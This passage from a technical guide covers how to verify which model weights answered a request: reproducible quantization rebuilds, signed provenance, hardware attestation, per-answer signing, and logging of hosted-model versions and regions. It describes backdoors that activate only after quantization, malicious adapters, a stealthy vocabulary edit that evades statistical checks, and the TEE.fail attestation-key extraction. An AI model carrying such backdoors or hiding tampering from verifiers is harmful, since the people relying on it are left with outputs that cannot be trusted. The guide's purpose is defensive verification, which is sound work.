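With both details, Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of the eight files on x86, the architecture of most Intel and AMD processors, and five on arm64, which Apple's M4 uses. The Q4_K_M copy of the largest model failed on both. That file was made with an older release that adapts the program to the exact processor it is built on, and none of the six configurations they tried reproduced the file. The other two failures on arm64 were Q8_0 files in which a single tensor differed. That tensor contained blocks of zeros that the two architectures store as different bytes with the same numerical value.

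All eight files come from one unusually open publisher, so verifiers will probably have less success with other publishers' files. The missing details are easy to supply. Turning contraction off changed one model's perplexity (a measure of how well it predicts text, where lower is better) from 10.744 to 10.750, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In July 2026, a contributor proposed turning contraction off by default in llama.cpp, but the project hadn't accepted the change by September.

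### The calibration file

Liu and Tsai used bartowski's published calibration files for these rebuilds. They also tried to recompute one of the files from the same model and sample text. The token counts matched in all 186 entries, but none of the entries had exactly matching values. The typical difference was about 0.005%, which was enough to change 141 of the 335 tensors in the quantized model.

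The converter therefore has to publish the calibration file itself, not just a recipe for making it, and include the file's digest in the signed record. The digest identifies the file but doesn't show that it is harmless. A converter could choose a file that steers the rounding in a particular direction, and a rebuild would reproduce the result without revealing this.

### What the converter should sign

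Liu and Tsai want the converter to sign a record of all the inputs as well as the result. For the example model, it would contain:

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Root digest of the signed original, and digest of the full-precision GGUF made from it | The rebuilder has to start from the same weights |
| Version of the conversion script | Another version may write different metadata |
| Format of every tensor | "Q4_K_M" doesn't determine it |
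| Digest of the calibration file, with a link to the file | Nobody may be able to recompute it |
| Quantizer release, compiler, processor type and build settings | Each can change the stored weights |
| Digests of the tokenizer, chat template and other metadata | Comparing tensors doesn't cover them |
| Digests of the finished file and of each tensor | The rebuilder can see where a difference is |

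The converter can put all this in a SLSA provenance attestation, which can hold the information but doesn't require it. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a more specialised format. According to Liu and Tsai, it records digests of the source, the quantized copy and the quantization program, plus an error tolerance for each layer. But someone on another platform can't use a digest of the program to work out how to build an equivalent one, and the draft doesn't require the calibration file.

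A developer can also make the quantized copies itself, so that users don't have to trust anyone new. IBM's *gguf* repository contains the automated process that converts Granite models. The repository also lists the software versions that worked for each model, such as llama.cpp b9850 for Granite 4.2. The developer still has to sign the new files.

### Rebuilding and comparing

With such a record, a third party can check the copy as follows:

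1. Check the developer's signature on the original and the converter's signature on the record.
2. Convert the original to a full-precision GGUF with the recorded script, and compare the digests.
3. Download the calibration file and compare its digest.
4. Build the quantization program from the recorded release with the recorded settings.
5. Quantize the model. Debian's *llama-quantize* manual page lists the options `--imatrix` for the calibration file and `--tensor-type-file`, which can supply the recipe.
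6. Compare the tensors, then the metadata. The tool in Debian's *llama-gguf-hash* (2026) hashes each layer separately and can check a file against a list of digests.
7. Sign the result and publish it in a transparency log, whether or not the copies match.

In step 6, the whole-file digest may differ even after a perfect rebuild, because the quantization program writes the calibration file's local path into the metadata. The rebuilder can ignore such paths but should compare the chat template exactly.

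Rebuilding the example model takes about 366 GB of disk space. The original and the full-precision GGUF take 140 GB each, and the two 4-bit copies take 43 GB each. A team that rebuilds a copy only for its own use gains little, because it can simply use the 4-bit copy it made from the signed original. Rebuilding is more worthwhile when a few independent rebuilders publish their results and thousands of users rely on them.

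### When the rebuild does not match

| What differs | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Formats of some tensors | A custom recipe | Copy the formats from the published file's header |
| Many tensors with the right formats | The environment or the calibration file | Check the calibration digest, then try contraction off and another processor type |
| One tensor | Blocks of zeros stored differently | Turn both versions back into ordinary numbers and compare them |
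| Paths or version fields in the metadata | Another machine or script version | Ignore the paths and use the recorded script |
| Tokenizer or chat template | A correction by the converter, or tampering | Compare with the signed original and reject unexplained changes |

If the weights still differ, the team can't conclude that the converter cheated, because the team may not have found the right environment. It should treat the copy as unverified and quantize the original itself. Liu and Tsai didn't test methods that quantize on a GPU, such as GPTQ and AWQ. If copies made with those methods can't be rebuilt exactly, a converter could run the quantization in trusted hardware.

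A copy that is very close to the rebuild may still have been tampered with. In one comparison of two honest builds, 0.22% of the weights differed, typically by 0.014 standard deviations. Changing a stored 4-bit number by one typically moved a weight about twenty times as far. By counting large differences, Liu and Tsai could detect randomly placed changes once they affected 0.02% to 0.2% of the weights, depending on how much they knew about the build environment.

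A careful attacker can stay below any such threshold. The researchers edited one word's entry in a model's vocabulary table, keeping every change small. The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". None of their statistical checks detected the edit, though an exact comparison would have.

### Checking random blocks

A rebuilder might also try to save work by recomputing only a random sample of blocks. If an attacker has altered m of the N blocks, one random check misses them with probability 1 − m/N. The chance that k checks find at least one altered block is:

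1 − (1 − m/N)^k

If 100 of 10,000 blocks are altered, the chance that 300 random checks find at least one of them is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. This formula allows the same block to be checked more than once. A rebuilder who never repeats a block has a slightly higher chance, 95.3%.

The chance of detection falls quickly when the attacker alters fewer blocks, and the edit that produced "hot" changed only a handful. With one altered block in 10,000, the same 300 checks find an altered block only 3% of the time. For a 95% chance, the rebuilder needs roughly 3 × N/m checks if the sample is a small part of the file. The example model has about 273 million blocks, so finding 100 altered ones takes around 8 million checks.

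Sampling doesn't save much downloading either. To check a block, the rebuilder needs the original weights it came from and must confirm that they belong to the signed model. The developer's manifest typically has one digest per file, so the rebuilder must hash a whole 20 GB file to authenticate any part of it. A random sample will soon include blocks from all seven weight files, and the rebuilder will then have to download them all. Sampling can expose widespread tampering, but a full rebuild is better whenever possible.

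### Models that misbehave only after quantization

Rebuilding a quantized copy from its source won't reveal that the source model is malicious. Rounding turns many slightly different full-precision models into the same 4-bit model, so an attacker can publish one that behaves well until somebody quantizes it. The rebuild still matches because the conversion is correct.

*Qu-ANTI-zation* (Hong, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2021) showed that quantization can activate a backdoor in an image classifier. Before quantization, the backdoor worked on 9% to 29% of the test images that contained its trigger. At 4 bits, it worked on 96% to 100%. Egashira and colleagues extended the attack to llama.cpp's formats. In one test, 99.9% of the code completions from a full-precision Llama model with 8 billion parameters passed an automated security check, compared with 20% from its Q4_K_M copy. Liu and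 Tsai briefly ran the published code on a much smaller model and didn't get a working backdoor, so the attack may take some skill to reproduce.

The attacker has to control the source model, so the risk is greatest with fine-tuned models from unknown publishers. The team should run its safety and quality tests on the exact 4-bit file it will serve, whoever the publisher is, because results for the full-precision model may not apply to that file.

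Egashira and colleagues found that adding a little random noise to the weights before quantization can disrupt such a backdoor and restore normal behaviour, but the right amount of noise differs between models. *ReQOR* (2026) repairs the quantized model by comparing its internal workings with those of the full-precision version on harmless inputs. Either method changes the finished file, so the team has to record it as a further step or a later rebuild won't match.

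### Adapters, merged models and format conversions

An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes how a base model behaves. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, show that an adapter can hide an attack even when no one has tampered with the base model or the quantization. Their content-moderation adapter labeled harmful requests of a chosen kind as safe 7% of the time on the full-precision base, the same rate as a harmless adapter. On quantized bases, the rate was 48% to 94%, depending on the quantization method. Merging the adapter into the base before quantization weakened the attack with some methods but not with others.

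The team should therefore test an adapter on the quantized base it will run on, and repeat the test if the quantization settings change. The attestation for the test should contain the digests of both the adapter and the quantized base, since the result applies only to that pair.

A merged model combines the weights of several models, so its record needs the digest of each source model, the proportions used, and the version and settings of the merging program. Floating-point differences can affect a merge too, so the team should record the build environment as it would for quantization.

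Format conversions that keep every number unchanged are the easiest to check. A team that converts a model from pickle to safetensors can load both files in an isolated environment and compare them tensor by tensor, without rerunning the conversion. Liu and Tsai converted one model to a full-precision GGUF and reproduced the published file exactly, including its metadata. A newer version of the conversion script gave the same weights but different metadata, so whoever converts the model should record the script's version even for this simple step.

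## Obtaining hardware attestation of the model a server is running

Even if the example team verifies its 140 GB model just before loading it, the team may not convince an auditor that this model produced a particular answer in January, because the team runs the server and could have edited the logs. Customers of a hosted model have the same reason to doubt its provider. With hardware attestation, the evidence comes from the processor, so the auditor doesn't have to trust the people who run the server as much.

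### Trusted execution environments

On a server, the trusted execution environment is usually a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine. The processor isolates it and encrypts its memory, so the host's operating system and administrators can't read that memory. AMD's technology for this is SEV-SNP, and Intel's is TDX. Some NVIDIA GPUs have a matching confidential mode, which matters for language models because the GPU does most of the computation.

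While the virtual machine starts, the hardware records measurements, which are digests of the firmware, kernel and other software. It can later sign them with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.

### One exchange, step by step

The AI company Cohere hosts open-weight models such as Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS on encrypted servers called vaults. The customer runs a small program, the proxy, that checks the vault before sending it anything. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes the exchange for a vault with an AMD processor:

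1. The vault generates a key pair as it starts. The private key never leaves the protected memory.
2. The proxy sends a nonce, a fresh random value. The evidence has to contain it, so nobody can replay an old recording.
3. The processor and the GPU sign their measurements. The signed evidence also covers the vault's public key.
4. The proxy checks the processor's signature against AMD's certificates. An NVIDIA service compares the GPU's measurements with NVIDIA's reference values.
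5. The proxy compares the software measurements with a list of approved values, which Cohere publishes and signs with Sigstore.
6. The proxy encrypts the request with the public key from the evidence and sends it.

If the proxy didn't use that key, a dishonest operator could pass on evidence from a genuine machine and answer the request on a different one.

For vaults with Intel processors, an Intel service checks the evidence and issues a token valid for a few minutes. The proxy then checks the token. The customer therefore relies on Intel to run the service properly as well as to make sound chips.

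The AMD vaults run on Microsoft's Azure cloud, which adds a step to attestation. Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* explains that the processor measures Microsoft's firmware, which runs a virtual security chip that records the kernel and operating system. Some of the platform firmware is closed source, according to Cohere's *Security Model*, so outsiders can confirm its version but can't inspect its code.

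Cohere's web app shows a green shield beside each vault that passes. Cohere warns against relying on the shield, because nothing ties it to the customer's own connection.

### Binding the weights to the measured software

A server usually loads the model's weights from disk after it has started, when the hardware has already taken its measurements. The customer therefore learns which program answered but not which weights it used. Every measurement can match even if the server loads a cheaper quantized copy or a different model.

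Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts models in trusted execution environments, closes this gap with an open-source tool called Modelwrap. It works as follows:

1. Modelwrap downloads a fixed revision of the model and packs the files into a read-only disk image. The same files always give the same image.
2. It cuts the image into blocks of 4 KB and builds a Merkle tree over them. The root digest is 32 bytes long.
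3. Tinfoil puts the root digest on the kernel command line, a list of settings that the kernel receives at startup. The hardware measures this line, so its evidence covers the digest.
4. When the server reads the weights, a part of the Linux kernel called dm-verity checks each block against the tree. If a block doesn't match, the server gets an error instead of the data.

The hardware measures the weights' digest and the kernel that enforces it, not the weights themselves. The server can't read any other weights from that disk.

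The example model would have about 34 million blocks. Each node of the hash tree holds 128 digests, so dm-verity can get from any block to the root in four more hashes. The tree adds about 1.1 GB, or 0.8%, to the image.

To connect this to the developer's signature, the team verifies its own copy of the model, runs Modelwrap on the same revision and compares the resulting root digest with the one in the evidence. It can't use the root digest from the OMS signature, because that digest covers a list of files, while Modelwrap's covers a disk image.

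The method also works when the weights are secret. Outsiders can't recompute the digest, but they can check whether it changes from one month to the next. A provider of a closed model could use this to show that it hadn't changed the weights, without revealing them.

### What it costs

Tinfoil measured how long a server takes to read model files from a fast solid-state drive with nothing already in memory. Checking every block made the reads take about 80% longer. At 5 GB per second, the example model would take 50 seconds to load instead of 28. Once the weights are in GPU memory, dm-verity does no more checking, so it doesn't slow the model's responses. Tinfoil expects a newer Linux kernel to improve reads by roughly 35%.

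The GPU's confidential mode adds its own overhead, mainly from encrypting data sent to and from the GPU. Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025), in *Mind the Trust Gap*, tested an NVIDIA H100 in this mode and found the added delay negligible for models of about 32 billion parameters or more. This suggests the delay may also be small for a 70-billion-parameter model, but the team should measure its own workload, especially if it needs several GPUs.

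### What customers can get today

Apple built Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI features too demanding for a phone. Apple promised that its devices would send data only to servers that prove they run publicly listed software (quoted in Willison, 2024). In *PCC* (2024), the security firm Trail of Bits objected that Apple effectively owns the keys behind this proof, so users still have to trust Apple.

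In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, where it runs on Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, at least two independent vendors now vouch for any component there that could leak user data. This answers part of the objection, although Apple still decides which software its devices accept. Apple's promises cover everything from firmware to application code, but the announcement doesn't mention model weights.

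Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a similar system for features on Pixel phones and other Google products. Its servers check one another against reference values that Google keeps internal. Google publishes digests of its application binaries, but as of November 2025 it was still planning to let outside experts inspect the hardware evidence. Google paid for an audit by NCC Group (2025), which spent 21 person-days on the architecture alone. Meta also runs a similar system, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*.

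Apple and Google designed these systems mainly to keep user data private. A user who wants privacy cares whether the software can leak a prompt, but may not care which weights it loads. A team that has to show which model answered also needs the weight digest.

| Offer | What the evidence covers | Does it cover the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Software from firmware to applications | Apple doesn't mention them |
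| Google Private AI Compute | Server software, checked inside Google | Google doesn't mention them |
| Cohere's encrypted vaults | Firmware, operating system, inference program and GPU | Cohere lists no separate digest |
| Tinfoil | The server's software and a root digest of the model | Yes |
| NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode | The GPU's firmware, driver and debug settings | No |
| Confidential machine rented from a cloud | The software that the customer starts on it | Only if the customer adds a digest |

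The large model companies don't appear to offer hardware attestation on their ordinary APIs. In 2025 Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a design for confidential inference. *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open alternative to Apple's system, points out that the design came without a deployable implementation. Customers of these APIs can at most run statistical tests on the answers.

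A reseller's attestation label can be misleading. Phala's *Claude Opus 4.8* page lists Anthropic's model with Intel TDX attestation, but Anthropic doesn't publish its weights, so the attestation most likely covers Phala's relay and not the machine that runs Claude.

### Checking providers that publish evidence

The public tracker *Is private inference real yet?* tests the evidence from four smaller providers, NEAR AI, RedPill, Tinfoil and Venice, every day. It found several faults in the spring of 2026. Some of RedPill's servers ran a development version of their operating system, with a startup script that let the operator log in as root. The hardware attestation accurately measured this insecure system, so a client that checks only for a valid signature would have accepted the attestation.

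On 5 May a client requested DeepSeek-V3.1 from NEAR AI, and the service substituted a Qwen model without notice. The client detected the substitution by comparing the model name it received with the one it had requested. The tracker also reports that a verification library from Phala decoded the tokens from NVIDIA and Intel without checking their signatures, so forged tokens would have passed.

A team that wants to use such a provider should therefore write down in advance which measurements, weight digest and model name it will accept, and refuse everything else. It should also test its client with a forged token to confirm that the client rejects it, just as it tests its signature check with a wrong identity.

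### Evidence for the team's own model

The team can also produce this evidence for the model it serves itself. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) describes confidential machines with NVIDIA GPUs that Google Cloud rents out, and an open-source kit that keeps prompts encrypted until they are inside the protected environment. Intel can independently check the evidence for some of Google's confidential services. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that Google announced the first confidential version of its own AI chips, the TPU 8tx, in November 2026. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists it as coming soon.

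The team could start its server on a rented machine with the model's root digest on the kernel command line, and save the attestation evidence at each start. An auditor in March could then check January's evidence. The team should have an outside service timestamp the evidence when it is saved, because otherwise the auditor can't rule out that the team produced it in March.

### Releasing weights only to an approved server

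In all these cases the customer checks the server. A developer who sends valuable weights to a customer's data centre needs to check the customer's server, because the customer could copy the weights. The developer can encrypt the weights and release the key only after attestation proves that the server runs approved software.

The confidential computing company OPAQUE published a specification for this in September 2026, the Weight Custody Manifest. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, explains how it works. The manifest identifies the weights and lists the software measurements that may unlock them. The developer signs it together with a custodian, who runs the service that holds the key. The release then goes like this:

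1. The customer's server asks the key service for a single-use challenge.
2. The server returns hardware evidence that covers the challenge, its software and a temporary public key.
3. The key service checks the evidence against the manifest.
4. If everything matches, it encrypts the model key with the temporary public key, so only that server can read it.
5. The server has to renew its permission at set intervals. If it misses one, it must stop serving and erase the key.

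The manifest can also refer to an OMS signature, which connects the locked weights to the developer's signed release.

The public demonstration tests less than this list suggests. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the demonstration runs the key service and the server in one ordinary Python program, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The program releases the key for an approved measurement and refuses it for a changed one. The 91 published test cases also use synthetic certificates and skip the GPU's cryptographic checks. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on a real H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, but anyone who adopts the specification has to repeat that test on their own machines.

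Software can match the approved measurement and still be unsafe. If the approved program has a function that exports the weights, the customer can use it. Siddique therefore wants the developer to check the serving program for ways to export the weights before approving it.

NVIDIA has a reference design for the same situation. Its *Trust & Threat Model* assumes that the customer's platform operator will keep the machine running but can't be trusted with readable weights or keys. The design doesn't protect the customer from a malicious system image supplied by the developer, so a cautious customer may ask for a source review or a reproducible build.

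Releasing keys only to servers with approved measurements makes routine maintenance harder. According to NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, a new kernel or driver changes the measurements, and someone has to approve the new values before the server gets its key back. If the customer needs an urgent security update at the weekend, the model stays offline until the developer approves the new values.

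### Physical attacks

Hardware attestation works only while the hardware keeps its signing keys secret. In October 2025 researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that extracts these keys. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that sits between the processor and a DDR5 memory module and records the traffic between them. The researchers built it from second-hand parts for under $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of around $170,000 for such equipment.

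The recorded data is encrypted, but the encryption is deterministic, so the same value in the same location always produces the same ciphertext. The attackers used this to recover an Intel machine's attestation key. When the protected program signs something with that key, it first fills a table with precomputed values and then looks up one entry for every few bits of the key. The attackers recorded each entry's ciphertext, observed which entries the program fetched during a single signature, and worked out the key from the sequence.

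The key came from a fully updated machine that Intel's system listed as trusted, and the researchers could use it to sign evidence for any software on any machine. They also passed off NVIDIA evidence from another computer as their own and ran GPU jobs without protection. A customer of such a server would have seen valid evidence whatever model was running. On AMD's newest processors, they extracted signing keys from software inside a confidential virtual machine.

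The Hacker News (2025) reports that the disclosure came weeks after two related attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, which worked on the older DDR4 memory.

The manufacturers don't plan to fix this. AMD classes physical attacks as out of scope in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), and Intel takes the same view. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has also indicated that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption, so they expect processors in use today to remain vulnerable.

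Some services now check that a machine is in a known cloud data centre, and some accept only individually listed processors. Apple keeps a public-style ledger of the hardware in its part of Google's cloud, and it can add entries but not alter them.

Who owns the machine matters a great deal when verifying which model ran. A provider with its own servers has the physical access needed to tamper with them and, if a cheaper model saves money, a motive. A provider that rents from a large cloud would need help from the cloud's staff. The example team should prefer a provider that rents, and ask for evidence of where the machine is.

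Attested software can also have ordinary bugs. A researcher earned $150,000 for a flaw in the program that sets up Apple's servers, which let an attacker write files with full privileges, according to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026). (This Sentry is a security company, not the GPU hashing system.)

### Signing each answer

Hardware attestation shows that a machine was running certain software, but it doesn't show that the machine produced a given answer. To prove this as well, the server can sign every answer with a key that the attestation covers. With each response, Cohere sends a certificate that the customer's program can check.

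Sharif proposes a common format in the same Internet-Draft that covers quantized models. It is one person's proposal, not an IETF standard, and it was due to expire on 2 October 2026. For each answer, the server would sign a record that contains:

- digests of the prompt and the answer;
- the model's name and version, and the digest of its weights;
- an identifier for the deployment;
- the time, a nonce and a sequence number.

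The server sends the signature and most of these fields in the response headers. For a streamed answer, it sends the signature at the end. A separate signed statement links the signing key to the weights and includes the hardware evidence.

Signing takes a fraction of a millisecond. The signature's value depends on who controls the key. If the key is available only inside a measured environment with a bound weight digest, the record is good evidence of which weights produced the answer. If the provider keeps the key on an ordinary server, it can enter any digest in the record. Even then, the provider can't later deny having sent that answer to that prompt.

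The draft expects a client to rebuild the signed record from the response, but the headers leave out the model version and the deployment identifier, so the client has to find them elsewhere. The draft also doesn't specify a fixed layout for the JSON, so it has the whitespace problem that the OMS envelope avoids. For the auditor in March, the main difficulty is the keys, because Sharif recommends replacing them at least monthly and withdrawing the old public key 30 days later. The team therefore has to save the key along with the answer.

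### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof, which needs no trusted hardware, could show which weights produced an answer. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer, it computes a proof that those weights produce that output from the customer's prompt. The customer can check the proof quickly and learns nothing else about the weights.

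The obstacle is the time needed to compute the proof. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang's *zkLLM* took up to 15 minutes on a GPU to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, although the proof was smaller than 200 KB. If proving time grows in proportion to parameter count, the example model would need about 80 minutes. Newer systems are probably faster, but the 2024 method would have to be about a thousand times faster to keep pace with a model that answers in five seconds.

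A provider could reduce the computation needed for proofs by proving only a few of its answers. It would sign every answer as it sends it, and the customer would later pick some at random and ask for proofs of those. Since the provider couldn't predict which answers the customer would pick, it would risk being caught every time it used a model other than the one it claimed.

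## Recording a hosted model's identifier, version, region and API version

To deal with a complaint in March about an answer its hosted model gave in January, the example team needs a record of the model it requested, the model the service reported, where that model ran and which request format applied. The team has to save most of this at the time of the call, because aliases change to point to different models, providers retire models and some logs expire after 90 days.

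### Three sources of evidence

| Source | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| The team's own configuration | What the team asked for | Which model answered |
| The response and the provider's logs | What the service reported about this call | Whether the report is true |
| The provider's documentation, saved that day | What the provider promised the names and settings meant | Whether the provider kept the promise |

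The documentation is the easiest of the three to forget, but the other two may make no sense without it. For example, an auditor can't tell from the names of two Anthropic models that `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias and `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a pinned version. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that pinned names used to end in a date, and that Anthropic dropped the date with the 4.6 generation. The team should therefore save that page too.

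### Aliases and pinned versions

A team that logs only an alias may never find out which release handled a call. In 2025, Anthropic's *Models overview* said that aliases moved to a new release "typically within a week". For a call made in that week, the release date doesn't show which version the alias pointed to.

Anthropic's API can look up the full name behind a model alias, according to Anthropic's *Mendapatkan Model*, the Indonesian edition of a reference page from 2025. The result is valid only at the moment of the lookup, so the team would have to repeat the lookup close to every call that matters. Using the pinned name from the start is simpler.

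OpenAI's `chat-latest` alias follows the model in ChatGPT. According to its changelog, OpenAI moved the alias to a new snapshot on 24 November 2026 and plans to keep moving it. For production, OpenAI recommends its GPT-6.2 models instead. A developer on OpenAI's forum complains in *More detailed information about models* that the API's list of models doesn't show where an alias points. A team that must use an alias should check whether the `model` field in the response contains the full version or only repeats the alias.

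Even an alias can stop working. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 1 December 2026 as the shutdown date for `chatgpt-image-latest`, six months after OpenAI notified developers.

The same release can also have several pinned names, because each platform has its own format:

| Platform | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API | `claude-haiku-4-5-20251001` | `claude-opus-5` |
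| Amazon Bedrock | `anthropic.claude-haiku-4-5-20251001-v1:0` | `anthropic.claude-opus-5` |
| Google Cloud | `claude-haiku-4-5@20251001` | `claude-opus-5` |

AWS, Amazon's cloud, offers models from several companies through Amazon Bedrock. For newer models, the team can no longer tell Anthropic's API from Google Cloud by the model's name, so it has to record the platform as well.

Anthropic promises that the weights and configuration behind a pinned name never change. The promise doesn't cover the software around the model, such as the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (which picks each word from the model's probabilities). Anthropic acknowledges that updates to these parts occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour.

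For example, an entry for 3 November 2026 in Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* announces that text from three existing models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, carries a watermark. Such watermarks usually work by influencing the choice of words. If this one does, the text can change slightly while the weights stay the same. The team should save the release notes too, although they only help with changes that the provider announces.

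### Deployment names and automatic upgrades

On Microsoft Foundry, which includes the service formerly called Azure OpenAI, a customer usually creates a deployment of a model, names it, and uses that name in the program's requests. If the customer names the deployment `support-chat`, neither the code nor the request shows which model it uses.

The team has to save the deployment's settings: the model, its version and an upgrade option. Microsoft lists three values for this option:

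- `OnceNewDefaultVersionAvailable` moves the deployment when Microsoft makes a newer version the default.
- `OnceCurrentVersionExpired` keeps the current version until it expires and then moves the deployment.
- `NoAutoUpgrade` never moves it.

The first value was the default in 2024, according to a Microsoft employee's answer in Gusain's *Version update* (2024). Suppose the team created `support-chat` in October and didn't change the option. If Microsoft changed the default version in December, the January answer came from a different model, even though nobody at the company had changed any code. A copy of the October settings would mislead the auditor. The team needs copies from shortly before and shortly after the call, and it can use the upgrade option to determine whether the version could have changed in between.

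Two deployments with identical settings can also run different model versions because, according to Microsoft, a newer version can appear in some regions before others. A team that runs `support-chat` in two regions should record each deployment separately.

Microsoft is previewing instant access, a way to call some models by name without creating a deployment. This puts the model's name back into the request, but the team has no deployment settings to save and has to check the documentation to see whether the name refers to a fixed version.

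### Retirement dates

Providers can retire a pinned version. Anthropic announced on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its own API on 30 November. A team that used the model in September and received a complaint in December could no longer use that API to put the same question to the same model.

On Bedrock, a model moves from Active to Legacy to End-of-Life. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle*, most models launched since 7 September 2026 have a Legacy period of six months, but some have only 45 days. After that, requests fail, and AWS doesn't move customers to another model. Models launched earlier spend at least six months as Legacy, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. AWS's dates can differ from the model company's, so the team should record the date for the platform it uses.

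Once AWS classes a model as Legacy, a customer who doesn't use it for 15 days may lose access. This is a particular problem for teams that keep an old model only as evidence. A team that switches its service to a newer model and wants to rerun old prompts on the previous one should therefore do so immediately, or send the old model a test prompt every week.

Microsoft's `NoAutoUpgrade` setting has a similar limit. Microsoft warns that a deployment still pinned to a version after its retirement date stops accepting requests. This is better for evidence than an automatic upgrade, because a failed request is easier to notice than a new model under the old name, but it is worse for customers. The team can avoid both problems by pinning the version, putting the retirement date in its calendar and upgrading before then.

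### The region called and the region that ran the model

The address a team calls doesn't always show where the model ran. On AWS, a request arrives in the source Region, and Bedrock may forward it to a destination Region. The customer allows forwarding by sending the name of an inference profile instead of the model's name. AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference* explains that these profiles have prefixes such as `us` and `eu`.

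AWS's *Unlocking AI flexibility in Switzerland* shows a record from 7 October 2025 for a request sent to Zurich. Shortened, it reads:

```json
{
  "eventTime": "2025-10-07T07:01:49Z",
  "awsRegion": "eu-central-2",
  "requestParameters": {
    "modelId": ".../eu.anthropic.claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929-v1:0"
  },
  "additionalEventData": {
    "inferenceRegion": "eu-south-2"
  }
}
```

`awsRegion` is Zurich, where the request arrived, and `inferenceRegion` is Spain, where the model ran. A team that had recorded only the address it called would have wrongly told an auditor that the model ran in Zurich.

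A profile for one area, such as the EU, can forward requests only within that area, and AWS promises never to change the profile's list of Regions. A global profile can forward requests to any commercial Region, and its list grows as AWS expands. AWS says global profiles are about 10% cheaper, so a team may well be using one without having considered location. Both kinds can use Regions the customer never enabled, so an account's list of enabled Regions doesn't show where a model ran.

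The team can save a profile's definition with one command:

```
aws bedrock get-inference-profile \
  --inference-profile-identifier <profile ID> \
  --region eu-central-2
```

In AWS's sample output, the machine-readable list has seven Regions, but the written description has only six because it omits Zurich. The team should keep the whole output and rely on the machine-readable list.

On Anthropic's own API, the team can set `inference_geo` to `us` or `global`, and Anthropic's *Data residency* says the response reports where the model ran in a field of the same name. If the team omits the setting, the API uses the default for its workspace, a subdivision of the account, so the team needs the workspace settings as well as the request to tell which value applied. These two options are much coarser than AWS's Regions. Processing restricted to the US costs 10% more on current models, so the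 bill provides a second record.

On Microsoft Foundry, the deployment type determines where a request may be processed. Global deployments may use any Azure region that has the model, and data-zone deployments stay within a large zone such as the EU. Microsoft states that standard deployments process requests in their own region, but Timewell, a Japanese site, quotes another Microsoft page under which requests may move between regions of the same geography "for operational purposes". A team with a legal duty to keep data in one country should ask Microsoft which rule applies and save the reply.

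According to Anthropic, Google Cloud has offered Claude models through both global and regional endpoints since Claude Sonnet 4.5. A regional endpoint guarantees the region, so its address is good evidence of which region Google promised. A global endpoint's address doesn't specify a location.

### API versions

An API version determines which settings a program may send and which fields the response contains. For Anthropic's API, the program sends the version as a date in a request header, such as `anthropic-version: 2026-10-21`. The program specifies the model's name in a separate part of the request, and only that name determines which weights are used.

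Anthropic's *API versions* lists 2026-10-21 as the next version after 2023-06-01. In the more than three years between them, Anthropic released successive generations of models under the same API version, so a record that gives only "2023-06-01" hardly narrows down which model was used. Conversely, the same pinned model can answer requests in the format of either API version.

Within one API version, Anthropic keeps the existing inputs and outputs but may add new ones. Since September 2026, for example, every response has contained a field called `diagnostics`. The program that saves responses should store fields it doesn't recognise instead of rejecting them.

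A new API version can still affect the answers indirectly. The 2026-10-21 version removed `temperature`, `top_p` and `top_k`, which control how randomly the model chooses words. If the team had set the temperature to 0 for steadier answers, its requests would fail until it deleted the setting. The same model's answers to the same question might then vary more.

The client library, the package a program uses to call the API, usually sets the version. Anthropic's Python library sends the new version by default from release 2.0.0 onwards. A developer who upgrades the library can therefore change the API version without editing the program. The team should record both the library's version and the version header it sent.

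Beta features have their own dated flags, which can affect how a model runs. For example, Anthropic's API can pass a refused request to another model, called a fallback. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, if a request names Claude Sonnet 5 as the fallback but uses a thinking setting that only Claude Sonnet 5.5 accepts, the result depends on the flag's date. With the flag dated 2026-07-01, the fallback runs with thinking off, but with the one dated 2026-06-01, the API rejects the request unless the team has chosen a thinking setting for the fallback.

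OpenAI puts the major version of its API, `/v1`, in the address. The formal description of the API has its own version number, 2.3.0, which is unrelated to any model. In a copy of its API introduction from July 2025, OpenAI promises to avoid breaking changes to the format but warns that behaviour can change between model snapshots.

Microsoft's management requests take a date as their `api-version`, and some model versions are also dates. A bare "2024-08-06" in a record could be either, so the team should label every date it stores.

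### Request IDs, fingerprints, tiers and sampling settings

A request ID is a unique label for one call. OpenAI returns it in the `x-request-id` header and recommends logging it so that its support staff can find the call. The ID is not evidence about the model, but it lets the team match an answer to an entry in the provider's logs. If a dispute arises, the provider can search for the ID as long as it hasn't deleted its records.

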